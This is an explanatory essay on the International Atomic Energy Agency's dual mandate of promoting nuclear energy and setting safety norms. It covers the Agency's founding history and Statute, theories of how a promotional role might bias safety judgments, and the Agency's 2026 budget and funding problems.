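# The IAEA's Dual Mandate of Promoting Nuclear Energy and Setting Safety Norms

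## Why was one agency told both to spread nuclear technology and to make it safe?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that began work in 1957. It helps its member states use nuclear technology in hospitals, on farms and in power stations. It also publishes safety standards for protecting people and the environment from radiation, and sends inspectors to check that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The first two jobs, promoting the technology and setting norms for its safety, make up the IAEA's dual mandate. Critics suspect that the promotion softens the safety judgments. Whether they are right matters because nuclear power is widely used. By the United Nations' count, 31 countries ran 417 power reactors in 2024, and another 62 were under construction.

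### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the Agency in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly that became known as "Atoms for Peace". His central idea was a bank to which the states with nuclear weapons would contribute uranium and other fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction. The new agency would store the material and distribute it for peaceful uses, leaving less for warheads. *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), by David Fischer, gives the fullest account of what became of this proposal. Fischer helped negotiate the Agency's founding treaty and then worked there for more than two decades. The Agency co-sponsored the book, so its frankness about failures is more credible than its praise.

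The uranium bank never really came into operation. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. *Looking back*, Fischer's article for the Agency's thirtieth anniversary, lists four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind, none of which was reactor safety: reducing the superpowers' stocks of nuclear material, distributing that material, checking that recipients used it peacefully, and spreading information. By 1957, none of the four looked likely to happen soon.

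The United States offered to spread a technology that it had spent years trying to keep secret, partly because the secrecy was failing. Britain and the Soviet Union already had the bomb, and other countries would learn the science with or without American help. The two superpowers were also competing for friends, and both offered research reactors to developing countries. American officials saw the danger. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, calls the promotion and the control of atomic energy "contradictory", since the success of one tended to hurt the other. John Hall, who directed the Commission's international division, asked whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because withdrawal would embarrass the president and leave the market to suppliers who worried less about weapons.

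In that argument, "control" meant control over bombs. When the negotiators spoke of the Agency's two aims, they meant promoting peaceful uses and preventing military ones. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an article by two lawyers who had advised the American side in the talks, calls these the Agency's "positive" and "negative" functions. The tension between promotion and safety that troubles critics today was hardly an issue in the founding debate.

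Eight states with nuclear know-how or uranium began drafting the Statute in Washington in early 1955. The Soviet Union, which had at first dismissed the plan, agreed that July to join the talks. Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India also joined, and the group of twelve settled most of the text in eight weeks in the spring of 1956. A conference of 82 states in New York approved it unanimously that October, and seventy of them signed it on 26 October. The Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, by which time 26 countries had ratified it, according to the IAEA's 1967 anniversary article *Ten Years Old*.

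States without nuclear technology wanted access to it, and the states that had it wanted assurance that their exports would not end up in weapons. So the statute's drafters made controls a condition of receiving help. Joining the Agency obliged a state only to pay its share of the costs. It had to accept inspection only of material or equipment it received through the Agency.

Bechhoefer and Stein expected members to fall into three groups: a few producers of fissile material who would never ask for anything, a middle group with uranium or technical skill who would both give and receive, and a large majority who would mostly receive. On that forecast, the controls would apply almost entirely to poorer members, and several developing countries at the conference likened the inspections to neo-colonialism. India, with some Soviet and French support, worked to weaken them and won a phrase limiting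 the Agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

### What the Statute requires

Article II of the IAEA Statute sets out the Agency's objectives in two sentences, neither of which mentions safety. The Agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace ...", and it is to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose. The word "health" appears alongside peace and prosperity as a benefit that atomic energy will bring, rather than as something that needs protection from it.

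The Statute introduces safety in Article III, the list of functions, as the sixth of seven items. Article III.A.6 authorises the Agency to "establish or adopt" standards for protecting health and minimising danger to life and property, in consultation with the other United Nations bodies concerned. Nothing in the Statute ranks safety against promotion when the two conflict, though the lower placement does not make the safety work any less lawful. A lawyer who reads treaties in the light of their stated purpose could even argue that the safety standards exist to serve the expansion of atomic energy.

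The safety standards bind the Agency in its own operations, such as its laboratories. They also bind a state in any operation that uses materials, services, equipment, facilities or information obtained through the Agency. They apply to other operations only on request, either from a state for its own activities or from the parties to an agreement between states.

The Statute gives the Agency some real powers over the projects it assists. Before approving a project, the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body, must consider whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate. The Agency may examine a reactor's design, require the state to follow the Agency's safety measures, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data". If the state fails to correct a fault, the Agency may suspend its help and take back what it supplied. The Board turned these provisions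 into working rules in *The Agency's Health and Safety Measures* (1960), applying the standards to any assisted operation "which may lead to a radiation hazard".

### One reactor, two legal positions

A small reactor in Jamaica shows why it matters how a country gets its nuclear equipment. The University of the West Indies in Kingston runs a Canadian-made SLOWPOKE research reactor of 20 kilowatts, about the power of ten electric kettles. It is the only reactor in the Caribbean, according to Our Today's *Jamaica becomes first CARICOM state to form regulatory body for nuclear safety*. Its enriched uranium came from Canada under a contract between the Agency, Canada, Jamaica and the United States, published in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 25 January 1984*. Under a later IAEA agreement, the United States supplied new, low-enriched fuel, again through the Agency.

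The reactor is therefore an assisted operation, and Jamaica must follow the Agency's standards in running it. A standard clause in the Agency's assistance agreements usually sets out this obligation. Law Insider's *Safety Standards and Measures*, a page from a database of contract language, reproduces the clause, which says that the government "shall apply" the Agency's standards to operations that use the assistance. An IAEA list of Jamaica's treaty commitments shows that the country has also been a party to the Agency's general agreement on technical assistance since 1989.

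If Jamaica had bought the same reactor and uranium directly from Canada, the reactor would pose the same danger as it does now, but the Agency's standards would not be binding unless Jamaica asked for them, alone or jointly with Canada. Jamaica's parliament could write all or some of the standards into law, or write different rules. Jamaica has not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty in the field, which covers only power reactors anyway.

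In practice, the Agency's role differs less between assisted and unassisted reactors than the law suggests. The Agency does not regulate even the reactors it assists. In Jamaica, a national authority administers the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Act, which the Agency helped to draft. The Act dates only from 2015, some three decades after the first fuel contract. When a five-member Agency team reviewed Jamaica's reactor, it recommended organisational and technical improvements, Power Technology reported, and the director of the Jamaican centre promised to carry them out. The Agency could have made the same visit to a reactor it had never assisted, if Jamaica had invited it.

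### How safety outgrew its place in the Statute

The drafters expected that nuclear goods would normally be traded as they were in Jamaica's case. Had that happened, Fischer points out, the safety standards would have become legally binding across much of the world. The best explanation for why one body received both jobs is probably that promotion was meant to give the Agency a way to secure safety, since it could insist on safe practice wherever it had help to offer.

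The Agency turned out to have little to give. Uranium was soon plentiful, and buyers found it simpler to deal directly with American or Soviet suppliers. In the few reactor sales that did pass through the Agency, its part was often a formality. As those sales dwindled, so did the powers that depended on them. The 1960 rules allowed up to two safety inspections a year of an assisted operation, but the Agency never formally appointed any safety inspectors, and its staff made only a few visits in the early 1960s. In 1976 the Board replaced routine inspection with advisory missions, which take place only if the state agrees.

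When the Agency's role as a nuclear supplier failed, its officials lost influence over safety and tried to regain it through law. *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?* (Hibbs, 2017) recounts that they sought binding standards as early as the 1960s, but the Board never agreed. Governments had their own interests to protect, but they also had arguments against binding standards. A binding minimum is hard to raise once many states have signed up to it, and an international regulator might blur the rule that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety.

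It is unclear how minor safety was in these years. According to the Agency's own 1967 article, people at the start mainly had in mind "the control of hazards" and the development of power. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's four tasks, though "hazards" may well include weapons. The Agency did useful technical work early on, issuing rules for transporting radioactive material in 1961 and basic radiation standards in 1962. In 1974 it began a large series of codes for power reactors. But the mood was confident. Fischer remembers safety staff who would praise nuclear power for having no smoking chimneys, no mining disasters and no bursting dams.

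The first shock came in March 1979, when a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. No one was physically injured. The Agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, proposed two treaties, one requiring states to give prompt notice of an accident and the other requiring them to help one another afterward. The Board rejected both because it thought guidelines would be enough.

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the outside world did not learn of it for two days. Experts drafted two treaties on nuclear accidents that July and August, and the member states approved them in September. During the Agency's post-accident meeting in Vienna, a Los Angeles Times editorial, *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, complained that the Agency had spent its thirty years encouraging nuclear power and guarding against weapons, and now needed to attend to reactor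 safety. The editorial left out the Agency's safety codes and standards, but it described the Agency's priorities fairly.

The Agency's safety work then grew, and the growth lasted. Its teams of visiting experts, who review how a power plant is run, made six visits in 1986 and eleven in 1989, and rich countries now asked for them too. Safety's share of the Agency's aid programme grew from about 8 per cent just after Three Mile Island to more than a quarter. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. It requires its parties to license and inspect their plants and to report to one another, but its drafters left out the Agency's detailed codes because they feared the codes would then be hard to change. Hibbs notes that the convention gives the Agency no power to make rules or to verify anything.

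Fischer and Hibbs largely agree that governments expand the Agency's role in safety after a disaster and limit its involvement when things go well. Even a disaster is not always enough. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, the Agency's staff proposed that states commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful members defeated the idea.

### Safety, security and safeguards

Safety is now usually counted as one of the Agency's three main areas of work, alongside verification and the promotion of peaceful uses. It can be confused with security and safeguards, which cover different dangers. Safety concerns accidents and radiation exposure, such as when a cooling pump fails. Security concerns theft and sabotage, such as when a gang steals a radioactive source from a hospital. Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that would reveal whether a government had diverted nuclear material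 to a bomb.

Safeguards, security and safety also have different legal bases. Safeguards rest on binding agreements, most of them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised to accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear activities. This went well beyond the original bargain, because these states had to accept inspection even if they took no help from the Agency. The Statute does not mention security, and the Agency's work on it grew from the 1970s onwards in response to smuggling and terrorism. Safety falls between the two, with a clear basis in Article III but very little compulsion on states.

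National regulators, not the Agency, license and close nuclear plants. The United Nations says the Agency has no mandate to enforce safety standards within a country. If an Agency team finds a serious defect, the Agency writes to the government and urges it to act. Such letters influence governments, especially those that need the support of foreign lenders or a nervous public, but governments may ignore them.

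### Who decides, and who else has a say

Three bodies run the Agency. The Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, has most of the power. It approves aid projects, safeguards agreements and the most important safety standards. The General Conference meets once a year, and every member state has one vote. It can approve the budget or send it back, but cannot rewrite it. Member states have long argued over how to divide the money between promotion, safety and inspections. The Secretariat is the Agency's staff, led by a Director General whom the Board appoints for four years with the Conference's approval.

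The make-up of the Board matters for the dual mandate. The Conference elects 22 of the Board's members, and the outgoing Board designates the rest based on how "advanced in the technology of atomic energy" a state is. Countries with large nuclear industries therefore always have seats when the Board votes on standards for those industries, and they have an interest in the outcome as well as expertise. Changing this arrangement or Article II would require a two-thirds vote of the Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members.

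The Agency shares its work on radiation and health with other bodies. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, co-sponsors the basic radiation standards. The dose limits in those standards come mainly from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which has no promotional role, assesses how much radiation people receive and how it affects them.

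In a dispute over weapons tests, India called for an end to all nuclear explosions. The United States hoped to deflect that demand and proposed a scientific committee instead. The committee, UNSCEAR, was set up in the mid-1950s, while diplomats were still drafting the Agency's Statute. Fischer observes that this made the United Nations, not the Agency, the watchdog on an important matter of nuclear safety.

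### How to count radiation and its harm

The becquerel measures the activity of a radioactive source in nuclear decays per second, which alone does not show how much harm the source can do. The sievert (Sv) measures the dose to a person, weighted for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. Most doses are given in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv); the average person receives about 2.4 mSv a year from natural background radiation. Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, in person-sieverts. A million people who receive 1 mSv each have a collective dose of 1,000 person-sieverts, and so do 10,000 people who receive 100 mSv each. To estimate deaths from a collective dose, scientists commonly use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, down to the smallest dose. The main evidence comes from survivors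 of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received high doses, and regulators extrapolate from there to low doses as a precaution. At a risk of roughly 5 per cent per sievert, a commonly used figure, the model predicts 50 eventual cancer deaths in either group. If there were a threshold at, say, 10 mSv, the radiation would cause no cancer deaths in the first group, but no survey could detect the difference, because cancer from other causes will kill more than 100,000 of those million people.

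## How could promotion bias a safety judgment, and what would show it?

An official can describe a dose of 1 mSv to each of a million people as 50 predicted cancer deaths or as no detectable rise in cancer, and both descriptions are accurate. The charge of bias against the IAEA could therefore be true even if no one there lies. An organisation with a stake in nuclear power may prefer the second description, and may make many smaller choices that favour nuclear power before anyone writes a headline.

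### Where judgment enters

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, traced such choices through animal studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Scientists can go wrong when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret the results. Douglas argues that where a mistake could hurt people, scientists have to weigh how bad each kind of mistake would be. Much of this weighing happens before outsiders see a conclusion.

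Promotion could first bias a safety judgment through the choice of question. If a government asks a team whether a reactor meets existing standards, even an honest team will not say whether the country should have built it. A study's design can also rule out an answer. Ohnesorge (2020), in *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, describes how industry-funded researchers tested bisphenol A, a plastics ingredient that mimics oestrogen, on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen. They found no harm, while many government-funded studies linked the chemical to cancer.

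Assessors can also ask for more evidence before they count a harm. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll reviewed the dangers of vinyl chloride, another plastics ingredient, he left brain cancers out of the mortality calculation. Only the study he was criticising had linked them to the chemical, and nobody had independently confirmed the link. Requiring confirmation is normal in science, but here it made the chemical look safer. Toxicologists later rejected his conclusion.

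Researchers in both cases could have replied that useful plastics matter too, and that they had weighed the risks differently from their critics. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose view Ohnesorge discusses, answers that research is biased when it breaks the conventional standards of its field to make a preferred result more likely. Ohnesorge objects that the conventions may themselves suit the industry. That objection matters for the IAEA because it helps write the conventions of radiation safety. An Agency report that follows international standards is not biased in Wilholt's sense, but the standards themselves could still favor the nuclear industry.

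Finally, assessors may depend on people who gain from nuclear expansion for money or for their next job. After Fukushima, critics raised a similar worry about Japan's nuclear regulator because it sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, according to *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral study of regulators with competing tasks. Scholars call the extreme form of such dependence regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) apply the term only where an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest. A decision that pleases the industry is weak evidence of capture, since it could also result from mistakes, coincidence or sound policy.

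Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, predicted that the US railway commission would come to see things as the railways did. Later writers often cited the letter as evidence of capture, although it contained only a prediction. Carpenter and Moss's standard is sensible for accusations against the nuclear industry, but it is too strict for a bias that starts in the Agency's own Statute, because a duty to promote could bias a judgment without any lobbying.

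### A worked example

Suppose a body must decide whether to announce a hazard that is real with probability p. A false alarm causes a loss of F, a missed hazard causes a loss of M, and a correct decision causes no loss. The expected loss is (1 − p) × F from announcing and p × M from staying silent. The body should announce when silence has the higher expected loss, which is when p exceeds F/(F + M).

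With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 0.10. Suppose a second body also promotes the technology, so it counts cancelled reactors and lost public confidence among the harms of a false alarm. This raises its F to 4 and its threshold to 4/13, or about 0.31. Both bodies then see the same unaltered evidence and agree that it puts the probability of a hazard at 0.2. The first announces the hazard because its expected loss is 0.8 if it speaks and 1.8 if it stays silent. The second stays silent because its expected loss is 3.2 if it speaks and 1.8 if it doesn't.

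The higher F may be justified. A false alarm can force people from their homes needlessly, or close a reactor that a coal plant then replaces. A body with no interest in nuclear power might give these harms too little weight, in which case a promotional task would correct the error.

The formula is a simple case of a rule in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019), which borrows a method doctors use to set cut-offs for medical tests. The full rule also accounts for how common the hazard is. In one illustration, which assumes that each kind of error does the same harm in both places, the rule sets the cut-off for an imperfect tuberculosis test so that it flags 1.6 per cent of healthy people in the United States and 78 per cent in Lusaka province, Zambia, where the disease was about 17 times as common.

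Prior beliefs therefore make it harder to infer bias from silence. Suppose the new evidence is four times as likely to appear if the hazard is real as if it is not. A body that had put the probability of the hazard at 6 per cent would now put it at about 20 per cent and raise the alarm. A body that had started at 2 per cent would reach only 7.5 per cent and stay silent, even with F at 1, so outsiders could easily mistake it for the promotional body.

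Kaivanto and Steel also work backwards from a decision to the values it implies. A body that stays silent at a probability of 0.2 is acting as if a false alarm were at least a quarter as bad as a miss. Critics can then dispute that ratio, but Kaivanto and Steel point out that the values that would justify a threshold may not be the ones that led anyone to choose it.

Some philosophers would do without thresholds, since scientists could publish the 20 per cent and let governments decide what to do about it. This would help, though the figure would still depend on the earlier choices that Douglas describes. In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) also doubt that social values should set thresholds, because they argue that such values run into the same difficulty as purely scientific criteria. The worry about the IAEA requires only that social values can move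 a threshold, whether or not they should.

### Agents with two jobs

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when one agent has several tasks and some are easier to measure than others. Its opening example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

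In a two-task version of their model, an agent puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into the other, and an employer pays a₁ and a₂ per unit of measured result. The agent's cost of effort, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task and the agent spends it on whichever pays more. If the first task pays more, the employer can raise a₂ to match. But if the second task is hard to measure, much of the agent's pay then depends on luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation. With independent measurement errors, that compensation is ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²), where r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors. As σ₂² grows, rewarding the second task becomes too expensive. The employer may then do best to pay a flat wage that rewards neither task, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

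Much of the IAEA's promotional work has visible results, such as a trained engineer or a reactor under construction. Good safety work prevents accidents, so its results are hard to see, and nobody can check an estimate of deaths from low radiation doses by counting the deaths. If member states reward what they can see, the model suggests that they will get too much promotion and too little safety work. The model applies only loosely, since Agency officials earn no commission on reactors. It also deals with effort, so it gives a reason to expect too few safety studies, but no reason to expect a well-staffed study to reach a lenient conclusion.

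*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the theory to American government agencies, which Congress rewards and punishes through budgets, hearings and changes to their powers. Biber, a law professor, expects an agency to do badly on a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if its officials are diligent, free of industry influence and in full agreement with Congress. Biber's examples include the Federal Aviation Administration, which must encourage air travel and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve drugs quickly and screen out dangerous ones. An agency could find better ways to measure the neglected goal, but old habits and the professional outlook of its staff often hinder this.

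Whether promotion biases safety judgments depends largely on whether the two goals conflict. Biber expects an agency to do better at both goals when work on one makes the other easier. Preventing reactor accidents probably helps the IAEA promote nuclear power, because an accident anywhere damages the industry's reputation. A high estimate of the deaths from a past accident does not help promotion. Biber's theory therefore gives more reason to distrust the Agency's assessments of harm than its advice on preventing accidents.

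Carrigan tested whether agencies that combine regulation with another job perform worse, using the White House budget office's scores for how well federal programmes met their goals. The 38 mixed agencies averaged 47.90 out of 100, and the other 106 averaged 56.94. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 per cent of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning. Within the mixed agencies, though, regulatory programmes averaged 49.00 and other programmes 48.23. If the second job had drained effort from regulation, the regulatory programmes should have scored lower.

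Confused priorities may explain part of the gap. About 29 per cent of staff in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work served the agency's goals, compared with about 32 per cent elsewhere. But in a later article, *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), Carrigan argues that one agency can do better than two when the tasks need coordination. The scores are only weak evidence about the IAEA, because the mixed agencies' other jobs went well beyond promoting an industry, and because a programme can meet its targets while misjudging a risk.

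### Other explanations for a lenient verdict

Even a clearly lenient report would not prove that promotion was the cause, because the governments that control the Agency might have wanted reassurance. Carrigan found similar political influence at the Minerals Management Service, which regulated American offshore drilling, sold the drilling leases and collected the revenue. From the mid-1990s, Congress and successive presidents pressed for more domestic oil, with public support, and the agency's priorities followed theirs, although politicians blamed its mix of tasks after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. At the IAEA, Board members with large nuclear industries could pressure the staff even if the Statute did not mention promotion.

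The Agency's safety teams also depend on invitations, and a government embarrassed by one review may not invite another. That would put pressure on reviewers even if the Agency did not promote nuclear energy. A judgment may also have been wrong because the Agency shared a mistaken belief that every competent expert held at the time.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same report, but they lead to different expectations:

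| Explanation | Bodies with no promotional task, given the same evidence | When the host government wants the harm to look large | Who narrowed the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | They find more harm, or announce it sooner | The Agency still plays the harm down | The Agency's staff |
| Control by member states | They agree, if the same governments control them | The Agency follows the most powerful governments | The Board |
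| Need for consent | They find more harm, if they do not need the host's permission | The Agency reports more harm | The host government |
| Shared beliefs | They agree | The host's wishes make no difference | Nobody in particular, because experts everywhere left out the same things |

UNSCEAR is the most useful body to compare with the Agency. It has no promotional task, but governments choose its members too, so comparing the two bodies' findings helps to separate the effect of promotion from that of state control. The comparison is fair only if both had the same evidence at the same date. If they also relied on the same experts, their agreement would be weak evidence that those experts were right.

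Honest errors need not be evenly split between overstating and understating harm. A body that warns of any hazard with a probability above 0.10 will warn of hazards with a probability of 0.2, and four out of five of those warnings will be false. An agency that claims to be cautious should therefore overstate harm more often than it understates it, and a run of errors towards reassurance would be suspicious. A short run would prove little, because if errors in either direction were equally likely, three independent errors would all be towards reassurance one time in eight. Critics also tend to study the reports that worry them, which makes a one-sided record more likely.

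A narrow question suggests bias mainly when the Agency's staff narrowed a broader request. Even then, they may only have wanted a question they could answer in the time available. The most direct evidence of bias would be a draft whose conclusions became milder after officials responsible for nuclear power objected.

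## Who pays for promotion, safety and inspections, and who runs them?

The Agency's nuclear power and safety officials work in separate departments, each under its own deputy director general. The Department of Nuclear Energy advises governments that want to build reactors, run them for longer or find fuel for them, and it runs the missions that assess whether a country is ready for its first plant. The Department of Nuclear Safety and Security drafts the safety standards and organises reviews of plants and regulators. Among the other departments, Nuclear Sciences and Applications works on medicine, food and water, Safeguards inspects nuclear material, Technical Cooperation manages aid projects, and Management looks after staff and money.

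All six department heads answer to the Director General, currently the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi. Because each department has its own head, a safety official could write a draft report that annoyed the nuclear energy department without defying their own boss. But if the two departments could not agree, the Director General, who is responsible for both, would decide.

It would also be wrong to count everything the Department of Nuclear Energy spends as promotion. The department helps countries store radioactive waste, dismantle old reactors and replace highly enriched fuel in research reactors, which reduces danger whether or not anyone builds another plant.

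### Three sources of money

Compulsory dues from members pay for nearly all of the regular budget, which is €442.1 million in 2026. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) bases these dues on the rates that states pay at the United Nations. It raises the rate of the largest payer, the United States, from 22 per cent to 25 per cent and leaves the 21 members with the lowest rate at 0.001 per cent each. It multiplies every other member's rate by about 0.962 so that the rates add up to 100 per cent. A country that pays 0.1 per cent at the United Nations has a "base rate" of about 0.096 per cent at the Agency.

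The Technical Cooperation Fund pays for most of the aid projects. Contributions are voluntary, but members agree on a target each year, which is €98 million in the draft budget for 2027. For 2026, the Agency expected €92.1 million for its core projects. Donations for particular projects and small payments from recipient countries would bring the aid programme's total to €129.1 million.

Extrabudgetary contributions are gifts on top of the dues, often for a purpose the donor chooses. *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) lists as "unfunded" €187.6 million of work that the staff want to do in 2026. The dues do not cover this work, and donors have not promised the money for it.

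The table shows the 2026 plan for the Agency's six major programmes, which roughly match its departments. Amounts are in millions of euros, and the percentages in brackets are shares of the column total.

| Major programme | Regular budget | Aid programme | Still to be raised | Total | Part of total covered by regular budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and nuclear science | 47.7 (11%) | 19.3 | 24.2 | 91.3 (12%) | 52% |
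| Nuclear techniques for development and environment | 49.2 (11%) | 75.0 | 28.6 | 152.8 (20%) | 32% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 43.1 (10%) | 34.1 | 62.0 | 139.1 (18%) | 31% |
| Nuclear verification (safeguards) | 172.4 (39%) | 0 | 51.3 | 223.7 (29%) | 77% |
| Policy, management and administration | 98.1 (22%) | 0.7 | 18.6 | 117.3 (15%) | 84% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.7 (7%) | 0 | 3.0 | 34.6 (5%) | 91% |
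| All programmes | 442.1 | 129.1 | 187.6 | 758.9 | 58% |

Safety and security receive just under 10 per cent of the regular budget, the second-smallest share. When voluntary contributions are included, their share rises to 18 per cent and the share for safeguards falls from 39 to 29 per cent. The regular budget covers less than a third of the planned safety and security work, and no other programme depends so heavily on money from outside that budget.

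The Agency depends on individual donors mostly for security, though, rather than safety. Nuclear security gets €7.3 million from the regular budget, and the Agency hopes to raise another €43.0 million, or 85 per cent of the total. The four safety budget lines, which cover emergencies, nuclear installations, radiation and transport, and waste, come to €80.9 million. The regular budget covers 38 per cent of that and the aid programme 42 per cent, and the Agency has to raise the other 20 per cent. If donors stopped contributing, the Agency's work against theft and sabotage would shrink far more than its work on reactor accidents.

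The figures also allow a rough test of the theory that an agency with two jobs will neglect safety. The budget line for nuclear power is €24.6 million from all sources, and the line for the safety of nuclear installations is €28.4 million. In a wider comparison, safety gets less, with €80.9 million for the four safety lines and €91.3 million for the whole nuclear power and science programme. Neither comparison suggests that promotion has left safety short of money, although nobody knows the right ratio. A much smaller share of the aid programme also goes to reactors than critics sometimes assume. Nuclear power gets €6.9 million of it, while human health alone gets €35.2 million.

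These totals are probably too optimistic. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, told the Agency's budget committee that voluntary contributions made up 34.7 per cent of the Agency's €708.2 million revenue in 2025. That is about €246 million, 5.1 per cent less than the year before. The 2026 plan requires roughly €315 million in voluntary contributions. Accounts and budgets do not use quite the same categories, but the gap is large enough that some of the planned work will probably not happen. Safety and security work is most at risk because it has the largest sum still to be raised.

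### What developing countries mean by balance

The Group of 77 wants the regular budget to reflect the "equal importance" of promotion (including aid), safety and safeguards. It also asks for a "balance between promotional and non-promotional activities" and more attention to the promotional ones.

If equal pillars meant equal funding, safety would benefit most. If promotion includes nuclear power, other nuclear techniques and the management of aid, it gets about €129 million from the regular budget, compared with €43 million for safety and security and €172 million for safeguards. An equal split would give each about €115 million. Safety and security would gain €72 million, with €58 million coming from safeguards and €14 million from promotion.

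For the Group of 77, "balance" means in practice that aid should not fall behind as other spending grows, and the Group wants the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund to move "in tandem" with the regular budget. The demand goes back to a bargain that Hibbs describes. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly increased the number of inspections, countries with advanced nuclear technology and countries without it agreed to link growth in safeguards to growth in the fund. Some participants thought the compromise cynical. Between 1970 and 1994, the yearly safeguards budget rose from $1.2 million to about $100 million, while the fund rose from about $5 million to about $50 million. The bargain thus protected the growth of aid but not its relative size, as the fund went from about four times the safeguards budget to about half of it.

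Both sides have good reasons to keep the bargain. The main payers can say that the Agency is legally bound to carry out safeguards. Hibbs writes that aid is the main reason most members belong. Only a fifth of members received aid in 1980. By 1990 nearly all did, including developed countries, but the least developed members still complained that most of it went to countries that were already moderately well off.

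No such bargain supported safety and security, and many developing countries resisted the expansion of security work. Rich countries that cared about security work paid for it themselves. The European Union, whose members are among those donors, now complains in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) that the Agency's security work is "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding". Safety and security seem to receive little regular funding more because of the deal over aid and inspections than because of any decision to put nuclear power first.

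Developing countries also won a discount, which the Agency calls "shielding", on the cost of inspections. The Agency splits each year's dues into a part for safeguards (€172.4 million in 2026) and a part for everything else (€266.6 million). Every member pays its base rate on the non-safeguards part, but shielded members used to pay much less than their base rate on the safeguards part. A small group of mostly rich countries made up the difference.

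The discount has almost gone. The Agency began phasing it out in the 2000s, over 7 to 25 years depending on the country. It still classes 122 of its 180 members as shielded, but only those in the last category still get a discount, paying 88 per cent of their base rate. The country with a base rate of 0.096 per cent owes about €256,000 for the Agency's general work and, without shielding, about €166,000 for safeguards. In the last category it would owe about €146,000 for safeguards, a saving of €20,000. On the present schedule, the discount will end in about 2032. Until then, the 32 unshielded members cover the shortfall.

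### Budgets that do not grow, and dues that arrive late

The countries that pay most have long tried to limit the Agency's budget. The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes the effort. It is by John Carlson and John Tilemann, and Tilemann saw the effects as chief of staff to two Directors General. From the 1960s the main Western contributors met as the Geneva Group to restrain spending across the UN system. In the 1980s they began to insist on zero real growth, which lets a budget rise only with inflation. Hibbs says zero-growth budgets began at the Agency in 1994. Over the same decades the Agency gained members and took on difficult inspections in Iraq and Iran.

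When governments thought a programme was vital, they often paid for it voluntarily instead of raising everyone's dues. This gave them more control over how the Agency spent the money. Carlson and Tilemann warn that voluntary funding can also give donors too much influence over the Agency's priorities.

The limit is tighter for 2026 and 2027. The staff proposed zero real growth, but members settled on zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget at the same number of euros while prices rise. The IAEA had estimated that it needed 3.8 per cent more each year to keep up with prices. It will therefore fall short by about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, when it misses both increases, or €51 million in all. The European Union called these real cuts and said they could not continue indefinitely without harming the Agency's work, but then agreed to support the 2027 draft. The Group of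 77 also objected, which leaves few members who defend the policy in public.

The more urgent problem in 2026 is that members do not pay on time. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), they owed the regular budget an unprecedented €124.2 million after the end of 2025. That is about 28 per cent of a year's dues. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the Agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

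The United States and China, which together account for 45 per cent of the budget, have increasingly paid late. In September, Carlson and Tilemann described their delays as "bullying behaviour". The Agency's remedy is weak. A member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay many months late every year without penalty. The staff have proposed a larger cash reserve, equal to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That is less than a third of what members owed.

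Late payment matters for safety judgments because it gives the largest payers leverage over the Agency that is unrelated to its promotional task. A Director General waiting for money from the United States and China has a reason not to offend either country.

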